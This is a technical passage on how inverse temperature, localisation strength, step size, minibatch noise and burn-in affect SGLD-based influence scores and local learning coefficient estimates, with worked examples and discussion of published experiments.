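The localised posterior depends on the inverse temperature nβ and the localisation strength γ, so changing either one changes the covariance that even a perfect sampler would return. In the three-point example, raising γ from 0 to 3 roughly halved the influence of the point 4, and an infinitely long chain at γ = 3 would still converge on the smaller value.

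### The ratio γ/nβ as damping

A quadratic loss shows how the two settings combine. Let H̄ be the Hessian of the mean loss at the trained weights w*, let Δ = w − w*, and suppose the gradient of the mean loss is zero at w*. Leaving out a constant, the exponent of the localised posterior is

−(nβ/2) ΔᵀH̄Δ − (γ/2) ΔᵀΔ = −(nβ/2) Δᵀ(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)Δ

The posterior is therefore Gaussian, with covariance matrix (1/nβ)(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹. To leading order, the covariance between an observable and the loss on example i is

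Cov(ℓ_i, φ) ≈ (1/nβ) · g_φᵀ(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹g_i

This is the damped influence function from the earlier Taylor expansion, with damping γ/(nβ). The expansion gave γ/β because it used the Hessian of the summed loss, which is n times that of the mean loss. The prefactor 1/(nβ) scales every score equally, so to leading order the ranking of examples depends on γ and β only through their ratio.

Along a principal direction with curvature h, the formula multiplies the two gradients' components and divides by h + γ/nβ. If γ/nβ is much smaller than every curvature, the divisor is essentially h, which gives the classical influence function. If γ/nβ is much larger than every curvature, all directions have nearly equal weight and the covariance approaches g_φᵀg_i/γ. Apart from the constant, this is gradient similarity, the dot product of two loss gradients, which ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues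 use it as a baseline.

A made-up network with two weights shows what happens in between. The first weight separates fruit from everything else and has a curvature of 10. The second separates lemons from oranges and has a curvature of 0.1. The loss on a lemon has gradient (3, 0.4) and the loss on an orange has gradient (3, −0.4), so the gradients are equal for the first weight and opposite for the second. The table gives each weight's contribution to the covariance of the two losses, multiplied by nβ.

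| γ/nβ | Fruit weight | Lemon–orange weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −1.600 | −0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | −0.800 | +0.091 |
| 3.5 | 0.667 | −0.044 | +0.622 |
| 100 | 0.082 | −0.002 | +0.080 |

A positive covariance means that the orange helps the network with the lemon. Without damping, the orange is harmful, because the loss curves so little along the second weight that a small disagreement moves that weight a long way. The covariance changes sign at a ratio of about 0.08. Above that ratio, damping keeps the second weight from moving far, so the shared fruit weight determines the sign.

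Raising nβ and γ in proportion keeps their ratio fixed but narrows the spread of the sampled weights. The leading term then shrinks like 1/(nβ), while the trace term, which describes the narrowing of the posterior, shrinks faster, like 1/(nβ)². The inverse temperature therefore controls how much of the estimate comes from effects other than damped classical influence.

### Ratios in published experiments

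The table below gives the ratio γ/(nβ) for the experiments of Kreer and colleagues, calculated from their published settings. The ratio acts as damping only where the quadratic approximation holds. The last column gives 1/√γ, the standard deviation of a weight in a completely flat direction.

| Experiment | γ/nβ | Spread in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, Inception-v1 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Language, Pythia-2.8B | 3.5 | 0.012 |
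| Scaling, Pythia models | 10 | 0.058 |
| Image retraining, ResNet-9 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Language retraining, Pythia-14M | 62.5 | 0.0045 |

For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues used settings with ratios between about 0.5 and 3.9. The retraining experiment on the same architecture therefore had at least sixteen times as much damping.

Kreer and colleagues set the damping of EK-FAC to 10⁻⁸ in the ResNet test, more than nine orders of magnitude below the Bayesian method's ratio of 50. The gap would be even larger if EK-FAC added its damping to the summed curvature instead of the mean. Under the quadratic approximation, the Bayesian method measured the response of a network held firmly near its trained weights, while EK-FAC measured that of a network almost free to move.

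Whether a ratio of 50 is large depends on the curvatures. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) cites a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a trained ResNet with 270,000 parameters. If ResNet-9 is similar, a ratio of 50 only partly damps the steepest directions and gives nearly equal weight to the great majority, whose curvature is close to zero. The Bayesian scores would then be close to gradient similarity in most directions. The two measures do not seem to be equivalent, though, because Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian scores predicted retraining better than gradient similarity did on ResNet-9. The steepest directions or the higher-order terms may account for the difference.

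The gap in damping also matters less than one might expect from the two numbers. For losses that are negative log-probabilities, the average squared gradient of single examples along a direction roughly equals the curvature there, provided the network's predicted probabilities are well calibrated. Gradients therefore tend to be small in flat directions. On average, a direction with curvature h contributes about h/(h + γ/nβ) to nβ times the variance of an example's own loss. With almost no damping, every direction that is not exactly flat contributes about 1. When γ/nβ is 50, a direction with a curvature of 150 contributes 0.75 and one with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.02. Damping thus acts as a soft cutoff that reduces the contribution of directions with curvature below γ/nβ.

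### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a control on resolution. Their theory concerns the modes of a language dataset, the patterns that Gordon and colleagues later used to explain clusters of tokens. Each mode has a strength, which for a bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens) is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a strength of 0.01. Removing all modes weaker than some cutoff gives a simplified dataset that keeps the dominant patterns.

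They then ask whether an SGLD chain could detect the difference. Imagine two chains that start from the same weights and receive the same noise, one using gradients from the real data and the other from the simplified data. At every step the missing modes push the chains apart by a small amount, and the pull toward w* brings them back together. Let A be a bound on the difference between the two gradients and M a bound on the curvature. If γ/nβ is larger than M, the pull wins, and with a constant step size the distance between the chains stays, with high probability, below approximately

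A / (γ/nβ − M)

From this Chen and Murfet bound the difference between the two estimates of the LLC:

nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ · B

Here Q bounds the slope of the loss, and B bounds the difference between the two losses at any one set of weights. Raising nβ increases both terms. A and B must then shrink to keep the bound equally tight, so the simplified data must include weaker modes. A colder chain can therefore be sensitive to rarer patterns, such as uncommon bigrams, that a hotter one may not detect.

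The theorem establishes what a hot chain cannot distinguish, but it doesn't prove that a colder chain will pick up the weaker modes. Its main condition is also hard to meet. Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for their experiments on Pythia-6.9B, so the curvature would have to stay below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the value of 150 for the small ResNet is five times this limit. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which they consider feasible.

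When every curvature h lies between 0 and γ/nβ, as the theorem requires, the divisor h + γ/nβ varies by at most a factor of two across directions, so the leading term of the influence is already close to gradient similarity. Chen and Murfet prove nothing about covariances between individual losses, so the idea that temperature sets the resolution of influence scores is an extrapolation from their work.

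### Lemons and oranges

Kreer and colleagues use this idea to explain a disagreement between their method and EK-FAC. For a photograph of a lemon, their method ranked oranges and apples among the most helpful training images for Inception-v1, whereas EK-FAC scored oranges as harmful. A similar reversal occurred for a photograph of a sea bird.

They suggest that both answers may be right at different resolutions. At a coarse resolution, any picture of fruit helps the network recognise fruit, but at a finer one, oranges make lemons harder to identify because the network has to distinguish them. They connect this to earlier work suggesting that networks learn broad categories before finer distinctions. Damping alone can also produce such a reversal, as in the made-up network above, where the orange is harmful without damping and helpful at every ratio in the table of published experiments.

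The same hypothesis could explain why the Bayesian method found few strongly harmful images. Its lowest scores were typically an order of magnitude smaller in size than its highest, while EK-FAC's lowest and highest scores were often similar in size. If harmful effects mostly come from fine distinctions, a coarse measurement would miss them.

Kreer and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. One is the trace term, which tends to make examples look helpful. It is relatively more important in hot chains, and the vision experiment had the lowest nβ of the five experiments, at 10. EK-FAC's approximations could also have produced the wrong sign.

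Rerunning the chains on the same images with different settings could help separate these explanations. Lowering γ at a fixed nβ would reduce the damping, so the oranges should become harmful if the resolution hypothesis is correct. Raising nβ and γ together would shrink the trace term without changing the damping, so a change of sign would suggest that the trace term is responsible. Kreer and colleagues propose varying the settings systematically in future work.

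### The local learning coefficient also depends on γ

The LLC estimate is nβ times the average excess loss. For a quadratic loss and the Gaussian posterior above, it works out as

λ̂ = ½ Σ_k h_k / (h_k + γ/nβ)

The sum has the same soft cutoff as before, so each direction with a curvature well above the ratio adds one half to the estimate, and directions with a curvature near the ratio add less. The correct value for the two-weight fruit network is 1, but the estimate is 0.38 at a ratio of 3.5 and 0.05 at a ratio of 100.

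Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of dependence in trained networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often abruptly, begins to generalise. Their two-layer networks learned addition modulo a prime number. When they varied only γ and the sampler's step size for one trained network, the LLC estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They describe the relationship between γ and the estimate as log-linear, and it held across several step sizes.

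They concluded that estimated values are hard to compare with theoretical ones, and that estimates can be compared with each other only if the settings stay constant. In their experiments they fixed nβ at 30 and γ at 5, a γ-to-nβ ratio of 0.17. They interpreted the absolute values only up to an unknown scale and tested whether the estimates grew linearly with the network's width and with the prime, as their theory predicted.

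Cullen and colleagues also advise raising nβ to keep a chain local before adding any localisation, because γ changes the target distribution. They describe estimating the LLC at several temperatures and extrapolating to infinite nβ, where the bias disappears in theory. Influence scores have no equivalent correction, because in a degenerate network the covariance need not approach a useful limit as nβ increases.

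### Comparing checkpoints and model sizes

When the settings are fixed, a difference between two checkpoints (saved copies of a network from different points in training) comes from the networks and not from the choice of posterior. But if training raises the curvature of the loss along some direction above the fixed cutoff, influences that depend on that direction will appear to emerge even if the examples' gradients have not changed. Adjusting γ at each checkpoint to keep the cutoff fixed relative to the curvatures would avoid this, but then each checkpoint would have a different posterior. Repeating the comparison at two or three ratios would show whether the conclusion depends on the ratio.

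In the grokking experiments, curvature and the LLC moved in different directions late in training. Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC and the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, and averaged them over 100 random seeds. Both peaked before the networks began to generalise, then fell together. Once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC continued to fall while the trace began to rise. They interpret this as the network becoming simpler while its remaining active directions became sharper. This is consistent with the quadratic formula, in which doubling a curvature already far above the cutoff doubles its contribution to the trace but barely changes its contribution to the LLC.

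Comparing networks of different sizes is harder, because the same γ does not hold them equally close to their trained weights. In flat directions each weight has a variance of 1/γ, so the typical distance from w* is about √(d/γ) for d sampled weights. A network with 100 times as many weights moves ten times as far at the same γ. Kreer and colleagues used the same settings for every Pythia model in their scaling test. This is reasonable for measuring time and memory, but it would not make the influence scores of the small and large models directly comparable.

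The localised estimate and the influence scores also depend on the scale of the weights, although the true LLC does not. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but one stores a weight as a number ten times larger and divides it by ten before use. Its gradient is then ten times smaller and its curvature a hundred times smaller, so the same γ/nβ damps that direction a hundred times as strongly. Larger and smaller models may differ in this way, because the typical size of their weights can differ.

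*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more limited comparison. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems drawn from sets of different sizes. Networks memorised the problems when the set was small and learned a general method when it was large. Because the LLC depends on the architecture, the researchers could not assign a value to either strategy in the abstract, so they compared trained networks instead. The estimates for memorising networks rose with the number of problems and passed the estimate for the general solution at around the set size where networks began to adopt the general method temporarily during training. This conclusion depends on which estimate is higher, so multiplying all the estimates by the same unknown factor would not change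 it.

### Why β = 1 is not used

Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as an effective dataset size, since training may not constrain a network as strongly as n observations constrain a posterior. Fixing β at 1 would remove this free parameter. For ResNet-9, with 47,500 training images and nβ = 200, β is about 0.004.

Chen and Murfet report that researchers moved away from Lau and colleagues' choice of inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, because SGLD behaved better at other temperatures. The theorem behind the LLC estimator holds for any β that is a fixed multiple of 1/log n.

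Setting β = 1 would also change what the influence scores measure. With γ left at 10,000, the ratio for ResNet-9 would fall from 50 to 0.21, so many more directions would contribute to the scores. Keeping the ratio at 50 would require a γ of about 2.4 million. The sampled weights would then be so close together that the higher-order terms would almost disappear, and the method would take a lot of compute to estimate the damped classical influence.

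A colder chain is also more sensitive to training that stopped early. If the mean loss still has a gradient ∇L at w*, the centre of the Gaussian moves by −(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹∇L. If γ/nβ is fixed, this shift does not depend on nβ, but the Gaussian's width shrinks like 1/√(nβ). Raising nβ from 200 to 47,500 would therefore make the shift about fifteen times larger relative to the width. The chain would sample around a point with lower loss than the trained network, and the scores would describe the neighbourhood of that point.

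## Step size, minibatch noise and divergence

The inverse temperature and the localisation strength set the distribution that a chain should sample from. The chain actually samples from a different one, because its steps have a finite length and its gradients come from minibatches. Running the chain longer removes neither error, but both have exact formulas when the loss is quadratic.

### The error for a quadratic loss

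Consider one weight with a Gaussian posterior of precision a, which means a variance of 1/a, and let u be the weight's distance from the posterior mean. The gradient of the log density is −au, so an SGLD step with full gradients is

u_{t+1} = (1 − εa/2) u_t + √ε η_t

where η_t is a standard normal random number. Once the chain has settled, the variance V of u is the same before and after a step:

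V = (1 − εa/2)² V + ε

Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (a(1 − εa/4))

This variance is always larger than 1/a, so finite steps make the chain spread too widely. The excess is small when εa is small and grows without limit as εa approaches 4. When εa exceeds 4, the factor 1 − εa/2 is less than −1, so each step overshoots the mean and lands further away on the other side, and the chain diverges.

In a localised posterior, a direction in which the mean loss has curvature h has precision a = nβh + γ. In plain SGLD, the direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size for the whole network. Strong localisation also limits it. With γ = 50,000, the chain diverges at any step size above 0.00008, even if the loss is flat.

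Minibatches add random noise to the gradient of the log density. If this noise has variance s², each step adds a further ε²s²/4 to the variance of u, and the formula becomes

V = (1 + εs²/4) / (a(1 − εa/4))

In the three-point example without localisation, a is 3. A minibatch containing only the point z gives a gradient of 3(w − z), which differs from the full gradient of 3(w − 2) by 6, 0 or −6, so the variance s² is 24. The table shows the influences an infinitely long chain would return, treating the distribution of its draws as Gaussian.

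| Gradients | ε | Variance relative to the posterior | Influence of 4 | Influence of 2 | Influence of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | – | 1.00 | −0.72 | −0.06 | +0.61 |
| Full | 0.1 | 1.08 | −0.79 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Full | 1 | 4.00 | −3.56 | −0.89 | +1.78 |
| One point | 0.01 | 1.07 | −0.78 | −0.06 | +0.65 |
| One point | 0.1 | 1.73 | −1.32 | −0.17 | +0.99 |

At ε = 1 the variance is four times too large, and the influences are too large by factors of about five for the point 4, sixteen for the point 2 and three for the point 0. These factors differ because the part of the covariance that comes from moving the mean grows in proportion to the variance, and the part from narrowing the posterior grows with the square of the variance.

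### How a large step can reverse a ranking

The three points keep their order in every row of the table. With more than one weight, the order can change because the error is larger in steep directions than in flat ones.

The made-up network that classifies fruit had a curvature of 10 along the fruit weight and 0.1 along the lemon–orange weight. Without localisation, the two weights contributed 0.9 and −1.6 to the leading term of the covariance between a lemon and an orange, for a total of −0.7. Suppose the step size makes εa equal to 3 for the fruit weight, and therefore 0.03 for the lemon–orange weight. The fruit weight's contribution rises fourfold to 3.6, while the lemon–orange weight's barely changes. The total becomes +2.0, so the orange appears to help the network with the lemon.

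Damping had the same effect on this pair because it reduced the contribution of the flat direction, whereas too large a step inflates the contribution of the steep direction. A positive score for the orange could therefore come from the choice of γ/nβ or from a faulty sampler. Repeating the run with a smaller step would help to distinguish the two causes.

### How much noise minibatches add

With a minibatch of m examples, the scaled gradient has noise of variance s² = (nβ)²σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the gradient between single examples. For a well-calibrated network, σ² roughly equals the curvature h. The minibatch term is then

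εs²/4 ≈ (nβ/m) · (εnβh/4)

Without localisation, the second factor equals the finite-step term εa/4, so the minibatch error is roughly nβ/m times the finite-step error. Localisation makes the minibatch error relatively smaller, because it adds γ to a but nothing to the noise. In the three-point example, nβ/m is 3 but the actual ratio of the errors is 8, because the points are more spread out than the squared loss implies.

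In the ResNet-9 experiment of Kreer and colleagues, with nβ = 200 and m = 1,024, the ratio is about 0.2. For Pythia-2.8B, with nβ = 2,000 and m = 64, it is about 31 if the sampler sums the loss over the tokens in a sequence, and lower if it averages the loss. Minibatch noise is therefore a greater concern in the language experiments than in the image experiments.

The error also depends on the curvature. Lau and colleagues ran plain SGLD on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, m = 2,048 and an nβ of about 4,600. If the steepest curvature were 150, the value Chen and Murfet cite for a smaller network of the same type, finite steps would add about 4% to the variance in that direction and minibatches about 8%. These errors seem tolerable, but steps this small make the chain move very slowly in flat directions.

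### Shrinking steps and constant steps

More general results cover non-quadratic losses whose gradients do not grow too fast. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* proves that averages along the chain converge to posterior averages when the step sizes shrink to zero and have an infinite sum. The proof does not need the common extra condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

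The best step-size schedule in that analysis shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t steps, and the typical error of an average shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for standard Monte Carlo, whose error shrinks like t^(−1/2). The slower rate is caused by the shrinking step size rather than the minibatches.

A similar balance applies to a constant step size when the number of steps T is fixed. The bias is proportional to ε, while the random error is proportional to 1/√(εT), because smaller steps cover less of the diffusion's time. The total error is lowest when ε is proportional to T^(−1/3), so a chain that runs eight times as long should use half the step size.

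With a constant step size, SGLD can sample poorly from the posterior when the dataset is large. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied the common practice of making the step size proportional to 1/n while keeping the minibatch size fixed. They assumed that the summed loss curves upward everywhere by at least an amount proportional to n. As n grows, SGLD's sampling distribution approaches that of ordinary SGD with the same step size. For Bayesian linear regression with one weight, they proved that the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero.

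Copying the three points a thousand times shows why. The dataset now has 3,000 points, so a is 3,000, and the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 to keep εa at 0.3. The finite-step error is unchanged, but the noise variance s² rises to 24 million because the gradient from each one-point minibatch is now multiplied by 3,000. The term εs²/4 is 600, and the chain's variance is 650 times that of the posterior. Almost all of this variance comes from the choice of minibatch, so removing the injected noise, which would turn SGLD into SGD, would lower it by less than 0.2%.

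Attribution avoids the worst of this problem because researchers choose nβ separately from n, so s² does not grow with the dataset if nβ stays fixed. Brosse and colleagues' result applies to β = 1 and is another reason not to use that temperature with small minibatches.

At β = 1, one could also shrink the step size faster than 1/n or enlarge the minibatch. If ε shrinks like n^(−b) and m grows like n^c, Brosse and colleagues recommend b + c = 2. The minibatch error for a quadratic is proportional to εn²/m, which this choice keeps constant. With a fixed minibatch size, the step size would then have to shrink like 1/n².

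### Subtracting the gradient at the trained weights

Brosse and colleagues also analysed a sampler that removes much of the minibatch noise. In place of the gradient of each example in the minibatch, it uses the difference

∇ℓ_k(w_t) − ∇ℓ_k(w*)

The difference between an example's gradient at w and its gradient at w* is zero when w = w*, so the choice of minibatch has no effect there. In the three-point example, the difference is (w − z) − (2 − z) = w − 2 for every point z, so minibatches add no noise at any w. Under certain assumptions, this sampler gets closer to the posterior as n grows, with a fixed amount of computation per step.

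The correction would fit attribution well, because the trained weights are already available and localisation keeps the chain near them. It requires a second gradient for each minibatch, which roughly doubles the computation in a sampling step. The forward passes that record losses would take the same time. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, one would also have to add the full gradient at w*, computed only once. Kreer and colleagues' update does not include the correction.

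The subtraction leaves any noise that grows with the distance from w*. Such noise arises when examples have different curvatures. If its variance at distance u is r²u², the formula for the quadratic becomes

V = (1 + εs²/4) / (a − ε(a² + r²)/4)

The variance is now infinite once ε reaches 4a/(a² + r²), which is below the full-gradient limit of 4/a. Suppose only one example in a hundred contributes curvature along some direction. The largest usable step is then a hundred times smaller with minibatches of one example than with full gradients, and about 2.5 times smaller with minibatches of 64. Directions in which only a small fraction of examples contribute curvature can therefore destabilise a chain even if their average curvature is not especially high.

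### Gradients that grow faster than linearly

For a quadratic loss, some step size is always small enough to prevent divergence. This is not true of every loss. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* gives the example of a density proportional to exp(−w⁴), for which the update with full gradients is

w_{t+1} = w_t − 2εw_t³ + √ε η_t

The drift always points toward zero, but it grows with the cube of the distance. Beyond |w| = 1/√ε, it carries the weight past zero to a point further from zero than where it started. With ε = 0.01, the boundary is at 10. Without noise, a chain at 11 moves to −15.6, then to 61, to about −4,400, and past a billion. Reducing the step size moves the boundary further out but does not remove it. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a chain that runs forever will eventually cross the boundary.

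Hitchcock and Hoogland collect several results of this kind. One, from 2011, shows that the Langevin algorithm with full gradients diverges whenever the gradient of the log density grows faster than linearly. Proofs that SGLD works therefore have to exclude this case. Many assume that the gradient never changes faster than some fixed rate. Others, including *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* and a 2015 analysis by Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, assume that there is a function F ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives that satisfies

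‖∇F(w)‖² + ‖∇ log p(w)‖² ≤ C · F(w)

for some constant C. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so this condition also limits the gradient of the log density to linear growth.

Deep linear networks violate these assumptions. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the squared loss of such a network with N layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The gradient is linear only when N = 1, which is also the only case without degenerate minima. The global guarantees therefore fail for every deep linear network with degenerate minima.

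The problem comes from losses like w⁴, whose curvature is zero at the minimum and increases away from it. A weight that has no effect on the loss does not cause it, because the gradient along that weight is zero everywhere. Localisation doesn't restore the guarantee. It adds a quadratic term to the exponent, so the cubic drift still dominates far from w*, and the extra pull slightly increases the overshoot.

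However, these results describe chains that run forever over the whole space of weights. With ε = 0.01, a chain for exp(−w⁴) that starts at zero would have to reach 10 to diverge, and the density there is e^(−10,000) times its peak value, so no practical run would get that far. With ε = 1, the boundary is at 1, and the chain crosses it almost immediately. Whether a chain stays stable therefore depends on the region it visits in the time available.

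This reasoning might explain why SGLD often works on degenerate networks, but it is not a proof. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They suggest that the main question is what determines the region a chain effectively covers.

### A benchmark with known answers

Without a guarantee, one can test samplers on problems with known answers. Hitchcock and Hoogland used the exact local learning coefficients (LLCs) of deep linear networks to compare plain SGLD, its RMSProp and Adam-like versions, SGHMC and SGNHT.

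They built networks of random depth and width in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 layers. For each network, they constructed weights that fit the task perfectly and had a known coefficient. They ran a single chain of 50,000 steps from those weights, discarded the first 90% and estimated the coefficient from the rest. The dataset had a million examples, and each minibatch had 500. They set γ to 1 and β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000.

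Every sampler's estimates had an average error close to zero at some step size. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions achieved this over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. With plain SGLD, the step sizes that gave this low average error also made a significant fraction of the runs diverge and return no usable estimate. The advantage of the two adaptive samplers was clear for networks of 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

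An average error of zero at one step size is fairly weak evidence that the chain samples the posterior well. The estimate is too low when the steps are too small for the chain to spread out in the time available, and too high when they are so large that the chain spreads too far. The error therefore passes through zero as the step size increases, even if the chain never samples the posterior well. The width of the range of step sizes that give accurate estimates is more informative.

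Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured order preservation, the share of pairs of networks whose estimated coefficients were in the same order as the true ones. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. These samplers ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values, so a chain that underestimates every coefficient can still be used to compare networks.

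### More and less degenerate minima

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran their main tests at what they call special minima, where the coefficient is as low as possible. In a separate test, they compared these with generic minima, which are usually less degenerate. Finding the exact coefficient of a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited this test to networks of up to about 10,000 weights. For each sampler, they used the step size that gave the best average accuracy.

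| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | too low, with high variance | accurate |
| RMSProp version | accurate or slightly too high | consistently too high |
| Adam-like version | accurate or slightly too high | consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | accurate | accurate, with lower variance |

For plain SGLD at special minima, larger steps caused more numerical failures without correcting the underestimate. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall at this size, although the adaptive samplers did better on large networks with special minima. Nobody has tested large networks with generic minima in this way, so the ranking of samplers there is unknown.

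Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates. Omitting the correction term, as their implementations do, might contribute, because without it a chain spends too long where gradients have been large. The loss tends to be higher there, which would raise the estimate. But it is unclear why the effect would be weaker at special minima.

Real networks may be harder to sample than any network in the benchmark. In deep linear networks, the LLC is exactly half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal weights. In other models it can be lower than that, but not higher. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover every kind of degeneracy that a chain may encounter.

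### Why it helps if a sampler fails visibly

The true LLC of a trained language model is unknown, so researchers can't choose the step size by minimising the error and can judge it only from the chain's behaviour. In the benchmark, the RMSProp version fails visibly above a certain step size. Its loss traces develop large spikes, and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2, where d is the number of weights, by orders of magnitude. The Adam-like version gets worse gradually, and its traces do not obviously show that the step is too large.

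The step size at which the chain diverges, ε_max, helps the user choose a smaller one. For a quadratic loss with full gradients, the variance at step size ε is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ε/ε_max). At half of ε_max the variance is doubled, although the loss trace looks steady. At a tenth of ε_max the excess is only 11%, so a user who finds ε_max and divides it by ten has a rough bound on the finite-step error.

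This rule doesn't limit the error from minibatch noise. In the three-point example, the chain diverges at ε = 4/3. At a tenth of that step size, with minibatches of one point, the variance is still twice what it should be. Noise that does not depend on the weights never makes the chain diverge, but comparing runs with different minibatch sizes would reveal it.

Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the comparison between plain SGLD and the RMSProp version on attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text. They estimated the LLC of a head at different points in training, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. With the RMSProp version, the LLC curves agreed better across step sizes and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, the RMSProp version returned error values, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates.

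The test supports the claim that the RMSProp version is easier to use, but it does not show which estimates are correct, because the true coefficients are unknown. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because both samplers use the same four numbers even though preconditioning changes the best step size.

Discarding failed chains can hide problems with the ones that remain. In their experiments on image classifiers, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for a whole group of training runs and removed divergent chains and negative estimates by hand. They report that these cases were rare. But if many chains in a group diverge, the surviving ones may also be close to the stability limit, where the variance is much too large.

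### The acceptance rate as a diagnostic

Lau and colleagues recommend monitoring the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance probability, which can reveal numerical errors before the chain diverges. They calculate it without rejecting any steps, and only for about one step in twenty to save computation. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

An average below this range means that the step size is too large and should be reduced. The printed advice is backwards, recommending a larger step when the rate is low and a smaller one when it is high. The formula for the proposal also defines the step size as half of the ε used here, so code that inserted ε directly would calculate the wrong probability.

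For the quadratic with full gradients, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio is

(εa²/8)(u_t² − u_{t+1}²)

With a single weight, this test is lenient. In the three-point example at ε = 1, the variance is four times too large, yet the average acceptance probability is still 71%. An average of 90% corresponds to a variance that is 45% too large.

The test is much stricter with many weights, because the logarithms for separate directions add up. If a million directions were equally steep, an average of 90% would mean that the variance in each was only about 0.3% too large. Trained networks fall between these cases, since they usually have a few steep directions and many flat ones. The average can therefore be acceptable even when there is a sizeable error in the steepest direction, which may contribute heavily to the influence scores.

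The test can also miss minibatch noise. Calculating the ratio from the loss and gradient on the current minibatch alone means treating that minibatch as the whole dataset. In the three-point example with minibatches of one point and ε = 0.1, the average would be about 99%, even though the variance is 73% too large. Using the full dataset for the occasional test would avoid this but take far more computation.

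The right step size depends strongly on the network, so one setting is unlikely to suit both a small model and a large one, or every checkpoint of the same model. In tests on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues reduced ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks with about 1,000 weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with 100 million, and increased the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. They chose one step size for each size class, but acceptance rates still varied between networks in the same class, and some were low enough to suggest unstable chains.

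### What agreement on the LLC leaves open

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and rejects steps. They used a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵, and SGLD used minibatches of 32. The samplers gave nearly identical LLC estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

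This setting favoured SGLD because Furman and Lau generated the labels from the network's own starting weights without adding noise. Every example therefore had a gradient of zero at those weights, and the choice of minibatch made almost no difference near the start of the chain. A language model cannot predict every token of its training text with certainty, so its examples still have different gradients at the trained weights. Two samplers that share a starting point and step size could also produce similar results if neither had spread out far enough.

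Even an accurate LLC estimate does not show that the covariances are accurate, because errors in different directions can cancel in the total. The step size can cause this. Suppose a quadratic loss has one steep direction and one nearly flat one. If εa is 2 in the steep direction and there is no localisation, the chain has twice the correct variance in that direction. If it has also barely moved in the flat direction, the LLC estimate is still about right.

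To leading order, the influence scores from this chain would double every effect that depends on the steep direction and omit every effect that depends on the flat one. The benchmark could not detect either error. A direct test would run a comparison like Furman and Lau's with noisy labels and a network small enough to allow full gradients, record the losses on individual examples, and compare the covariance matrices from the two samplers.

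## Burn-in, chain length and checks of convergence

Even with a suitable step size, a chain can give inaccurate covariances because it starts at an unusual point, the trained weights w*, and moves slowly. As the noise pushes the weights away from w*, the losses on most examples rise, then level off and fluctuate. This shared initial rise, or transient, can make the losses appear related even when they are not.

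### How the transient adds positive covariance

Suppose a chain records the following losses on a training example and a query.

| Draw | 1 (w*) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Query | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Both losses rise until about the fifth draw, then fluctuate around 2.0 and 1.5, mostly moving in opposite directions. The estimate depends on how many early draws are left out.

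| Draws discarded | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.83 |
| First two | 0 | 0 |
| First four | −0.016 | −0.71 |

The training example appears to help the query when all ten draws are used, but to harm it when the first four are dropped. Six draws are far too few for a reliable estimate, but including the transient was enough to reverse the sign.

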